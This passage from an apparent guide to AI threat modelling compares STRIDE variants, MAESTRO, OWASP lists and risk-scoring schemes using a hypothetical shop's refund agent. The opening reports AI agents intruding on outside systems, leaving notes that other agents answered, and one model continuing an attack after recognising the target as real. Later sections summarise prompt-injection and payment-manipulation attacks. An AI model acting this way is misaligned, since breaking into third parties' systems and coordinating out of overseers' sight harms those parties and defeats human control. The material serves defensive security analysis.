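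For Hugging Face, the same event was an outside intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI announced its involvement, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. A conventional STRIDE table of Hugging Face's servers would have suited the intrusion well. Whether a harm has an outside attacker can therefore depend on whose system the team has diagrammed.

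Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* disputes that the model "escaped", since it stayed on OpenAI's servers and ran commands elsewhere. The article also warns against attributing human motives to models. A news report had described an agent leaving notes for future versions of itself, and the article suggests they could have been reminders to get round the model's limited memory. According to OpenAI, such notes usually did begin as a form of memory, but agents on other tasks then read and answered them. The warning is still useful for threat modelling, because a team can list "an agent uses shared storage to contact other agents" as a threat without deciding what the agent wanted.

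The incident prompted a review at another developer, Anthropic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs that found six in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests had left the machines connected, so the models did not have to defeat a sandbox. Most of their written reasoning treated the real targets as part of the exercise. In four runs, one model identified its target as real and carried on, while a newer model in another run stopped.

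STRIDE would have helped less here, because the staff would probably have drawn a sealed boundary where there was an open connection, and every row would have been based on that error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Someone needs to check the diagram against the real machines before anyone uses it to list threats.

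### Versions of STRIDE for AI

Several researchers have kept STRIDE's categories and changed what goes into them. Mauri and Damiani did this for machine learning with STRIDE-AI, the method they present in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). Users first list the assets at each stage of a model's life, such as the training data and the trained model. They then apply failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique for listing the ways each part could fail, and match each failure to the STRIDE property it would damage.

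Starting from failures helps because a team can ask how a dataset might go wrong before asking who would want to spoil it. The method suits organisations that train their own models. The shop rents a finished model, so its staff could examine few of the training assets, and a list of those assets would not lead them to the refund tool.

The 2026 method is separate work that happens to share the name. It gives each STRIDE category a new meaning for AI:

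| STRIDE category | Meaning in the 2026 STRIDE-AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers a well-known model and records users' prompts |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Someone plants training examples that make the model misclassify certain inputs |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Missing logs prevent anyone from tracing a harmful output to its cause |
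| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated questions recover patients' data from a medical model |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially made inputs use as much computing power as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt gets the model to ignore its safety training |

The new meanings are useful, but a team that used them instead of the old ones would miss some ordinary threats. Threat A would have no obvious category, because the stranger impersonates a customer, not a model. Threat B wouldn't have one either, because the leaked order comes from a database, not the model's training data. The shop would do better to check both meanings of each category.

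ASTRIDE avoids this problem by keeping the six categories and adding a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. Bandara and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper of the same name. The new category includes prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and interference with the agent's reasoning, so threat D clearly belongs in it. Their software uses AI models to read a diagram of the system and draft a list of threats. A single extra category is easy to remember, but it groups quite different problems together, and an agent that causes harm unprompted doesn't fit well in a category for attacks.

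Shostack + Associates instead wrote a new checklist for the parts of a system that use a language model, which *Why PHANTOM-B?* presents as a counterpart to STRIDE. Its eight items are prompt injection, hallucination (made-up output), anthropomorphisation, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and bias. Several of these need no attacker. Over-reliance, for example, could lead an employee at the shop to approve a $900 refund because the agent's summary of the case sounded confident. This checklist is the only one of the four that explicitly includes people's mistaken beliefs about the model.

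### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers. A team looks for threats within each layer and then for ways in which trouble in one could spread to another. Applied to the shop, the layers look like this:

| Layer | Part of the shop's system | Possible threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The provider's language model | The model follows instructions in an email (threat D) |
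| 2. Data operations | The help library and order database | A manual contains false text (threat E) |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The agent program | The program fetches any order the model asks for (threat B) |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | The computers that run the shop's software | A thief takes over a server |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs of the agent's decisions | Nobody notices a sudden rise in refunds |
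| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls and privacy rules | An employee's old password still works |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Outside tools and other companies' agents | A supplier's agent gives false stock levels |

The fifth layer is especially useful for the shop, whose diagram contains no logs or tests of the agent's decisions. STRIDE users can overlook these omissions because they examine only what is in the diagram. The seventh layer matters less until the shop connects its agent to other agents.

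Some threats could go in more than one layer, so *Beyond the Mandate* uses layer 1 only for threats that depend on the model's behaviour, and assigns threats involving altered tool descriptions according to what the attacker changed. Another team could reasonably choose a different rule and get different totals for each layer, so the totals are a poor guide to where a system is weakest.

### Catalogues of known threats

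A team can also start from a list of what has gone wrong elsewhere. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK. It groups techniques by what an attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, and includes case studies. STRIDE-AI compares security frameworks and notes that ATLAS has no procedure for assessing a particular system. ATLAS is also organised around attackers, so a team would need another source for accidents.

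OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter and comes in ranked order (LLM stands for large language model). The August 2026 edition has these entries:

| 2026 rank | Threat | Meaning | Previous rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text in the input changes the model's behaviour | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 |
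| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from elsewhere is unsafe | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or disrupts the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | A false output seems credible enough to act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions or other text meant to stay hidden | 7 |
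| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index used to find relevant documents has flaws | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti calls the latter the biggest climb on the list. Improper output handling moved furthest, falling five places even though OWASP broadened its definition. Hidden context exposure, previously called "system prompt leakage", now also covers descriptions of tools and retrieved documents.

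Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, according to Invicti, the vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and records of past incidents for the other quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the new evidence had sharpened how the project prioritises risk. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, points out that Wilson also works for a security company.

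Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the incident databases.

That is plausible, but the same argument could be used to defend a high rank for any threat with few incidents. The count may also be low simply because vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in published software. An email that fooled one shop's agent would probably never appear in them. For either reason, the low count is poor evidence that prompt injection is rare. It doesn't show that defences are working, as Invicti concludes.

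Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. OWASP attributes this to wrong answers now often leading directly to wrong actions. For instance, if the shop's agent misreads the returns policy, it may wrongly issue a refund as well as give the customer bad advice.

The published weights don't fully explain the order. If OWASP had averaged the two sets of ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti says the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If both ranked it second, it would have scored 2 and come first. OWASP may have combined vote totals and incident counts instead of ranks, or its editors may have used their judgement.

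OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, it covers autonomous behaviour such as goal hijacking, misuse of tools, abuse of privileges, poisoned memory and rogue agents. The language-model list treats the model as one component of an application, while the agentic list deals with models that act. The shop's agent fits both descriptions, so the shop's staff would need both lists.

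The shop's five threats compare with STRIDE and the language-model list as follows:

| Threat | STRIDE category | Closest OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|
| A. Someone poses as a customer | Spoofing | No close match |
| B. One customer's records are shown to another | Information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| C. A flood of long requests runs up cost | Denial of service | Unbounded consumption |
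| D. Instructions hidden in an email trigger a refund | Elevation of privilege | Prompt injection; excessive agency |
| E. False text is planted in the help documents | Tampering | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses |

Threat A is missing from the OWASP column because it is an old kind of fraud that happens to involve an agent, so a team that used only the AI list could miss it. The shop also should not copy OWASP's ranks into its own worksheet, because they reflect the concerns and records of a whole industry. A shop whose provider already caps its monthly bill, for example, has less reason than most to worry about threat C.

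### How many AI threats plain STRIDE finds

*Beyond the Mandate* includes a direct test of whether STRIDE users need these additions. The paper examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents make purchases that users have authorised with a digital signature. In one attack in the paper, a user asks an agent for a camera costing at most $50. The seller's catalogue includes a note that the purchase may need a limit of $80, and the agent asks the user to authorise that amount. The user agrees, the seller charges $80 and every signature is valid.

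The researchers used MAESTRO to compile a catalogue of 48 threats to the protocol. Without mentioning MAESTRO or the catalogue, they then described the system to STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to draft STRIDE threats. They ran it once for each of five architectures, such as a marketplace with many sellers or a setup in which buyers' and sellers' agents share tools, and got 124 threats in all. A second language model compared these with each entry in the catalogue, and the researchers checked every match it proposed.

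STRIDE-GPT covered 32 of the 48 threats, 19 fully and 13 partly. It added no new threats, since all 124 of its threats matched something already in the catalogue.

| Kind of threat | Fully covered | Partly covered | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on a distorted version of what the user wants | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| The system credits an action to the wrong party | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
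| The system trusts unsafe software or a false partner | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| An authorisation does not match the transaction it is used for | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Records cannot show who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

STRIDE-GPT did best on threats where an action is credited to the wrong party, which is close to spoofing. It did worst on missing records, even though STRIDE has a category for repudiation. The groups are small, so one or two different verdicts would change this pattern, but STRIDE-GPT also missed threats that aren't peculiar to language models.

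The overall figure of two thirds is uncertain too. The researchers ran STRIDE-GPT only once per architecture, and its output varies, so further runs might have found more threats. They checked the matches proposed by the judging model but not the cases where it found no match, so the tool may have found some of the 16 threats counted as missed. Two outside specialists confirmed that all 16 were valid threats and did not duplicate the ones already matched, but they did not judge whether STRIDE-GPT had found them. Some of the shared background in the descriptions may instead have raised the figure by making the tool's threats more like the catalogue's.

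The researchers also compiled the catalogue themselves, and the test treats it as the full list of threats, so it can't reveal any that both methods missed. The absence of additions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a broad STRIDE threat had to match only one of 48 detailed entries to count as already known. A fairer comparison would use a list compiled by people who had worked with neither method, or the faults that testers later found in a working system. No complete public version of the payment protocol existed at the time of the tests, so the researchers had to build their own.

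## Scoring threats with general-purpose rating schemes

The shop's staff now have a list of five threats, A to E, and need to decide which to deal with first. Worksheets made for AI take most of their columns and formulas from older schemes that engineers and security teams designed for other systems. Six of these matter most:

| Scheme | What the rater judges | How the ratings combine | Result |
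|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-impact grid | Likelihood and impact | Multiply them | A score, such as 1 to 25 |
| FMEA | Severity, occurrence and detection | Multiply them | A score from 1 to 1,000 |
| DREAD | Damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability | Average them | A score from 1 to 10 |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Eight likelihood factors and up to eight impact factors | Average each group, then use a grid | One of five levels, from Note to Critical |
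| CVSS v4.0 | Eleven or more properties of a flaw | Look up a score and adjust it | A score from 0 to 10 |
| SSVC | A few facts about a flaw and who it affects | Follow a decision tree | An action |

### The likelihood-impact grid

The simplest scheme has two ratings. Michael Howard of Microsoft, writing in CODE Magazine soon after the company's security push of early 2002, told readers to rate a threat's damage and its likelihood from 1 to 10 and multiply them, for a maximum of 100. Many worksheets use 1 to 5 instead. These are illustrative ratings for the shop over the next year:

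| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Someone poses as a customer | 3 | 3 | 9 | Order numbers are fairly easy to find; each fraud costs up to $200 |
| B. One customer's records are shown to another | 2 | 5 | 10 | It takes an unusual mix-up, but a stranger could learn someone's home address |
| C. A flood of long requests runs up cost | 4 | 2 | 8 | Anyone can send emails; the staff would notice the bill and stop it |
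| D. Instructions hidden in an email trigger a refund | 4 | 4 | 16 | Anyone can try it, and a trick that works can be repeated all day |
| E. False text is planted in the help documents | 3 | 4 | 12 | It takes a supplier's account, but many customers could call the fraudster |

The order is D, E, B, A, C. Suppose the staff label scores of 15 or more High, 8 to 14 Medium and below 8 Low. Only D is High. If a second rater thought mix-ups between customers were common enough to give B a likelihood of 3, B would score 15, which would rank it above E and make it High too.

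Some teams draw the 25 combinations as a grid and write a severity band in each cell instead of multiplying the two scores. NIST's lookup table works this way. A grid is more flexible than a formula, because a team that shares Microsoft's worry about rare catastrophes can write High in every cell of the highest-impact row.

The same staff with the same beliefs can rank the shop's threats in a different order under each scheme. The choice of method therefore seems to matter, although Howard thought it unimportant so long as a team was realistic and consistent.

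### FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Mauri and Damiani borrowed to find failures in machine learning, also includes a common way to rank them. Engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, then multiply the three to get a risk priority number. The detection rating is higher when a failure is harder to catch, from 1 if existing checks would almost certainly catch it before it did harm to 10 if they almost certainly would not.

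The shop could add a detection column to its grid, keeping the scale of 1 to 5:

| Threat | Likelihood × impact | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| E | 12 | 5 | 60 |

Threat E moves to the top because the agent's replies would look normal and the victims would be talking to the fraudster, so the shop might not find out for weeks. Considering how hard a threat is to notice is useful for an AI system, whose mistakes often look like ordinary output.

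The extra column can also lead raters to count the same fact twice. Threat C got an impact of only 2 because the staff would notice the bill, and it now gets a detection rating of 1 for the same reason. Raters can avoid this by judging impact as if nobody noticed the problem early, but the form needs to include that instruction.

### DREAD

DREAD came out of a security push for Microsoft's Visual Studio, according to David LeBlanc, who described the scheme with Howard in their book *Writing Secure Code*. On his Microsoft blog in August 2007, LeBlanc recalled the book's rule: rate five factors from 1 to 10, add them up and divide by 5. Here are illustrative ratings for threats D and B:

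| Factor | What a high rating means | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | The harm is severe | 5 | 9 |
| Reproducibility | The attack works every time | 6 | 3 |
| Exploitability | The attack takes little effort or access | 9 | 4 |
| Affected users | It harms most users | 3 | 8 |
| Discoverability | An attacker could easily find the weakness | 9 | 4 |
| **Mean** | | **6.4** | **5.6** |

Reproducibility and exploitability are easy to confuse. LeBlanc, who calls reproducibility "reliability", explains that it is how well an attack works once someone has launched it, whereas exploitability is how much work it takes to launch. Discoverability is about attackers finding the weakness, while detection in FMEA is about the owners noticing the harm.

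Threat D comes first, as it did on the grid. However, Cyral, a data-security company, notes that the original book told raters to give discoverability a 10 every time. Many security professionals believe that someone will eventually find any weakness, so they see no reason to lower the score of a well-hidden one. With a 10 for both threats and the other ratings unchanged, D rises to 6.6 and B to 6.8, so B now comes first. D had ranked higher only because it was easier to discover.

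LeBlanc himself found a worse problem with the average. A nuisance such as pop-up advertisements, rated 1 for damage and 10 for everything else, scores 8.2. A weakness that would destroy the universe but is very hard to find, rated 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else, gets the same score, which he called "an obvious malfunction".

He still thought the five factors were sound, and proposed a better way to combine them:

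1. Rate each factor low, medium or high, counting as 1, 2 or 3.
2. Start with the damage rating. Add up to 2 points if reproducibility and affected users are high enough. This gives a severity from 1 to 5.
3. Add up to 4 points for exploitability and discoverability. This gives a priority from 1, which means "won't fix", to 9, which means an urgent security bulletin.

Damage therefore affects severity more than any other single factor. Exploitability and discoverability come later because they depend on the situation. LeBlanc gives the example of a flaw that an attacker can use only after logging in remotely as a user. Such a flaw is nearly useless against a home computer but may be easy to exploit on a company network.

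Microsoft had already published another variant in *Threat Modeling* (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2003), a chapter of a guide to securing web applications. This variant adds up ratings of 1 to 3. According to a copy of the text from In-Portal, totals of 12 to 15 are High, 8 to 11 Medium and 5 to 7 Low.

To compare the versions, count ratings of 1 to 3 in the shop's table as low, 4 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high:

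| Version of DREAD | D | B | D, discoverability at maximum | B, discoverability at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratings from 1 to 10 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Total of ratings from 1 to 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| LeBlanc's revised priority | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

All three versions put B first if discoverability is at its maximum. Otherwise, D comes first in two versions and ties for first in the third. LeBlanc's revision fixes the problem he found, but the shop's order still depends on discoverability, which he described as a guess at best. He warned readers to think before applying his system or any other, and said Microsoft was not using it much.

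In another post, Microsoft's *dread and the phb*, LeBlanc argues that DREAD covers only part of risk. A fuller account would include whether anyone is actively exploiting the weakness, what they would gain and whether the fix could cause trouble. The owner's loss can also be much larger than the attacker's gain, as when a thief does $2,500 of damage to a car to steal a $50 stereo. In Threat B, a leaked address may likewise be worth nothing to the customer who receives it but seriously harm the customer who lives there. LeBlanc would write managers a paragraph instead of giving them a DREAD score.

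### Why Microsoft moved to a bug bar

*The DREAD Pirates*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, gives several reasons why Microsoft replaced DREAD. The first is that nobody had defined the middle of the scale. Raters may agree on a 1 or a 10 but disagree on whether damage is a 6 or a 7. Shostack had similarly warned in 2008, while still at Microsoft, that numbers on undefined scales can make a judgement look like the output of an algorithm.

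This matters more once a team sets a cut-off. Suppose the shop fixes everything above 6.5. Under the first set of ratings, D scores 6.4 and B scores 5.6, so the shop would fix neither. Setting discoverability to 10 raises them to 6.6 and 6.8, so it would fix both. One extra point on any of D's factors would also raise it to 6.6, so whether the shop fixes D can depend on a difference that raters can't reliably judge.

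The third problem is that discoverability can change overnight. A weakness that deserves a 1 may deserve a 10 once somebody posts it on a public mailing list. If the shop had left B alone at 5.6, a post explaining how to make the agent mix up two customers would raise its score to 6.8. The likelihood rating in any worksheet can change too, but DREAD's users were rating bugs to decide whether to fix them before release, and an outsider's post could invalidate that decision afterwards.

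Microsoft product teams used DREAD to rank the bugs they found themselves, but flaws reported from outside were ranked under different rules. The two methods repeatedly gave different rankings for the same bugs, which led to the bug bar, according to Shostack + Friends Blog. The change was probably gradual, since LeBlanc said in 2007 that the Office team was still using the old DREAD and that some other groups used a version with different weights.

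A bug bar is a written list of kinds of flaw with a fixed severity for each. The rater finds the description that fits and reads off the severity. The shop might write this one:

| Severity | Kind of flaw | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A stranger can take money without an employee's approval, or read many customers' records | A, D |
| Important | One customer can see another's record, or customers receive dangerous false information | B, E |
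| Moderate | Someone can run up costs or slow the service | C |

The severity stays the same whether an employee or an outsider finds the flaw, and however widely the flaw is known. Raters have less to disagree about because they choose between descriptions rather than between a 6 and a 7. However, the list does not rank threats within a band, and it rates threat A the same as D although A came fourth on the grid. The staff also make most of their judgements when they write the list, so a badly written bug bar would produce the same wrong rating every time. It would need a new line whenever someone found a kind of flaw that its writers had not considered.

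Shostack + Friends Blog makes two further criticisms of DREAD. Counting affected users makes a serious flaw in a flight simulator look less important than the same flaw in Word, although the simulator's developers should fix theirs too. DREAD also leaves out what a fix would involve. A team may leave a threat that scores 10 alone because the only fix is to remove a feature that customers rely on, and may fix a minor one because it takes five minutes. According to the post, other systems share this fault, and a bug bar does not solve it either. A separate column for effort, like the one in the UK government's table of controls, would help.

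### DREAD with worked examples for each rating

DREAD still has users. One security professional wrote on a mailing list that his company's testers found its scoring clear and consistent. Shostack (2019) replied, in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, that anyone who gets consistent scores must have added something to the original. That might be as simple as examples of what counts as a 7 or a 3. He was complaining that people use one name for different methods, but his point is also the best defence of DREAD, because a team can define the numbers if the main problem is that they are undefined.

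Mozilla's *Security/DraftDREAD* defines ratings for threats to the Firefox browser, with only four allowed per factor. For damage, 0 is a crash that leaks nothing, 1 is a leak of information that doesn't identify anyone, 3 is a leak of information that does, and 5 is an attacker controlling the browser or damaging the operating system. Threat B would clearly be a 3 on this scale. According to Cyral, the OpenStack Security Group, which looks after open-source software for running data centres, likewise defined seven damage ratings between 0 and 10.

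Example scores help raters agree only if the examples don't overlap and they cover the threats being rated. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a chapter for students, gives 5 for damage if "information disclosure has occurred" and 8 if an attack has compromised non-sensitive user data. Threat B is an information disclosure, so it could be a 5. It also exposes user data, which suggests at least an 8, and the scale has no entry for sensitive user data. Two raters could therefore follow the instructions and still differ by three points. The shop would do better to write examples from its own system, such as 3 for one customer's address and 5 for a hundred customers' addresses, and to test them on a few threats first.

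A commenter on LeBlanc's blog suggested another way to keep ratings consistent: rate a whole batch of threats together, then place each new one by comparing it with those already rated. This should suit a small team that keeps its old worksheets. Neither approach deals with the other objections, though. Even when ratings are well defined, a threat rated 6 can fall just below an arbitrary cut-off, and a discoverability rating can be out of date within days.

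### The OWASP Risk Rating

The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology defines its ratings in more detail. For each of 16 factors, the rater picks from a short list of descriptions, each with a number from 0 to 9. Eight factors concern likelihood, four concern technical impact (loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability) and four concern business impact. OWASP recommends using the business factors if the rater has enough information to judge them.

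These are illustrative ratings for D and B:

| Factor | Lowest and highest options | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | None (1) to security penetration skills (9) | 3 | 1 |
| Motive | Low or no reward (1) to high reward (9) | 4 | 1 |
| Opportunity | Full access or expensive resources needed (0) to none needed (9) | 9 | 9 |
| Size of group | Developers or administrators (2) to anonymous internet users (9) | 9 | 9 |
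| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible (1) to automated tools available (9) | 7 | 3 |
| Ease of exploit | Theoretical (1) to automated tools available (9) | 5 | 3 |
| Awareness | Unknown (1) to public knowledge (9) | 9 | 4 |
| Intrusion detection | Active detection (1) to not logged (9) | 8 | 8 |
| **Likelihood (mean)** | | **6.75** | **4.75** |
| Financial damage | Less than the cost of a fix (1) to bankruptcy (9) | 7 | 3 |
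| Reputation damage | Minimal (1) to brand damage (9) | 1 | 5 |
| Non-compliance | Minor violation (2) to high-profile violation (7) | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy violation | One individual (3) to millions of people (9) | 3 | 3 |
| **Business impact (mean)** | | **3.25** | **4.00** |

An average below 3 is Low, from 3 to below 6 is Medium, and 6 or more is High. The rater then looks up the severity:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
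|---|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Medium impact** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low impact** | Note | Low | Medium |

Threat D comes out High and B Medium, the same order as on the original grid. But D ranks above B only because the form's privacy scale has no zero. A false refund exposes nobody's personal data, yet the lowest option is 3, for a violation affecting one person. If the rater wrote 0 instead, D's impact would average 2.5, which is Low, and its severity would drop to Medium, level with B.

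Averaging also hides extreme harm, as it does in DREAD. Suppose a threat would bankrupt the shop but got the lowest possible scores on the other three business factors. Its impact score would be (9 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 4 = 3.75, which is only Medium.

The likelihood factors fit attackers better than accidents. Threat B gets 1 for skill and 1 for motive because two customers with the same name have neither. These ratings lower its likelihood score, even though a harm that needs no skill or motive could happen on any busy day. Even for attacks, practitioners have argued for years about how to weight skill. OWASP now warns readers of this debate at the top of the page, points them to more established methods such as NIST's, and no longer accepts edits on the subject.

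The definitions are hard to stick to, even in OWASP's own worked example. Seven of its 16 ratings match none of the listed options. For instance, OWASP rates motive 2, although the only options are 1, 4 and 9. The example is still useful because it shows how business impact can change the overall rating. The likelihood is Medium and the technical impact is High, so the risk would be High on technical impact alone, but OWASP rates it Low because the business impact is Low.

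The scheme is meant for teams to adapt by adding factors, weighting them or rewriting the options. OWASP suggests adjusting the numbers until the results match a panel of experts' ratings. This should make the scores more acceptable to those experts, but if they share a blind spot, the adjusted worksheet will reproduce it.

### CVSS v4.0

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates flaws in software and hardware, such as a bug in a web server that lets strangers run programs on it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) is the current specification, from a US non-profit that supports incident response teams. A rater has to choose a value for each of 11 Base metrics:

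| Base metric | Values, most severe first |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker must be) | Network, adjacent, local, physical |
| Attack complexity (security measures to get round) | Low, high |
| Attack requirements (other conditions that must hold) | None, present |
| Privileges required | None, low, high |
| User interaction (what a victim must do) | None, passive, active |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the flawed system (three metrics) | High, low, none |
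| The same three losses in other systems | High, low, none |

Base metrics describe the flaw itself. One Threat metric records whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether someone has published working attack code, or neither. An organisation uses Environmental metrics to record how much the affected system matters to it and to override Base values that don't apply. If nobody fills in the Threat and Environmental metrics, the calculator uses worst-case values, which include treating the flaw as already under attack. Supplemental metrics, such as how hard it is to recover, add context without changing the score.

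Unlike DREAD, CVSS v4.0 has no simple formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups of roughly equal severity, and asked experts to compare examples from the groups. FIRST used their answers to put the groups in order, and then fitted the order to the available scores. To score one flaw, the calculator takes these steps:

1. It finds the flaw's group from five sets of levels. For instance, attack vector, privileges and user interaction together give one of three levels. The five sets have 3, 2, 5, 3 and 3 levels, and 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270.
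2. It looks up the group's score, which belongs to the most severe combination in the group.
3. For each set of levels, it takes the gap between this score and that of the next group down. It multiplies the gap by how far the flaw lies from the top of its group towards the bottom, and ignores any set with no lower group.
4. It averages the results, subtracts the average from the group's score and rounds to one decimal place.

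For example, suppose a group scores 8.6 and its two lower neighbours score 0.8 and 1.2 points less. A flaw halfway towards each neighbour loses the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.5, so it scores 8.1. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical. The scale is ordinal because the numbers come from an ordering.

The shop's threats fit this scheme awkwardly. A rater would probably score threat D as a network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction and causes a low loss of integrity. The attack works only some of the time, and the closest way to record this is to set attack requirements to "present", which FIRST applies to flaws that an attacker may have to try repeatedly to exploit. Threat B could get the same values, but with a low loss of confidentiality instead of integrity, and the two threats would then have the same score.

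The tie depends on how seriously the rater takes the leak of one customer's home address. FIRST's definition of a high loss of confidentiality includes leaks of limited information that have "a direct, serious impact". If the rater thinks the leak meets that test, B moves to a more severe group and D does not. Ties may be common for AI systems. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three other schemes to 56 attacks on language models and found little variation.

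FIRST says the score is only one input to a decision. The score leaves out the number of customers affected and the money lost, two of the things the shop cares about most. FIRST also wants people to label a score CVSS-B if it uses only Base metrics and CVSS-BTE if it also includes Threat and Environmental metrics. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of flaws, supplies only the Base metrics, so a company that copies its scores is ranking flaws by a worst case that may not apply to its own computers. An agent that the shop built itself would have no published score to copy.

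### SSVC

Some critics think security teams should stop turning these judgements into numbers. In the mailing-list exchange that Shostack joined, Dave Aitel summarised three objections to CVSS from a paper by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT group: it converts descriptions into numbers without good grounds, higher scores may not mean higher risk, and people apply it inconsistently. In 2019 the university's Software Engineering Institute, working with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, produced an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Users answer a few questions about a flaw and follow a decision tree to an action.

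CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the agency's own tree. It has five inputs: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives an attacker, whether the attack can be automated, how widely essential services depend on the affected product, and how much the public could suffer. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What CISA recommends |
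|---|---|
| Track | Fix it within the usual time for updates |
| Track* | Fix it within the usual time, but watch it more closely |
| Attend | Tell supervisors and fix it sooner than usual |
| Act | Tell supervisors and senior leaders, and fix it as soon as possible |

Different organisations need different decision trees. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* covers suppliers, who write a fix; deployers, who install it; and coordinators, who pass reports between the parties. Some of its trees include the outcome "Defer", which means not acting for now, though many organisations would still fix a deferred flaw within perhaps 90 days.

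The shop might draw a small tree of its own:

- Has anyone used this threat against us or a similar shop?
  - Yes: **fix it now**
  - No: could one person repeat it many times by email?
    - Yes: **fix it before the next release**
    - No: **review it in three months**

If nobody has exploited either threat yet, D needs fixing before the next release and B can wait three months. If a customer then reports seeing somebody else's order, B moves to "fix it now". The staff don't have to recalculate a score or argue about whether it passes a cut-off.

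The tree is also wrong, or at least incomplete. Threat B has the highest impact rating on the shop's grid, yet it gets the slowest response because neither question is about harm. This kind of mistake is easy to see in the tree but harder to spot in an average of 16 factors. The staff could correct it by adding a question about whether a single occurrence would seriously hurt a customer.

A decision tree for flaws in finished software may not suit a system that is still being designed. Before the shop's agent exists, the first question, about past attacks, separates the threats only if similar shops have reported trouble. The staff would have to rely on the questions about harm and repetition, and could add the first question once the agent was answering real customers.

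## Scoring threats with worksheets made for AI

The general-purpose schemes have no place to record that the shop's agent can issue refunds on its own, or that it may respond differently to the same email tomorrow. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds this information to a CVSS score. A rater scores the flaw with CVSS, then rates the agent on ten factors that could make the flaw more dangerous. The rater also adjusts the score for known attacks and existing defences.

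AIVSS is still a draft, and its formula has changed substantially. In version 0.5, from 2025, the score is the average of a score for the flaw and a score for the agent. Huang (2026) announced the next major draft, version 0.8, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In that version, which still seems to be current, the agent's ratings can raise the CVSS score but not lower it. The same threat can be rated Medium in one version and Critical in the other.

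### The ten agent factors

The rater gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up, for a total between 0 and 10. These are the definitions OWASP gives in version 0.8, in shortened form:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only on non-critical tasks or in a sandbox | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
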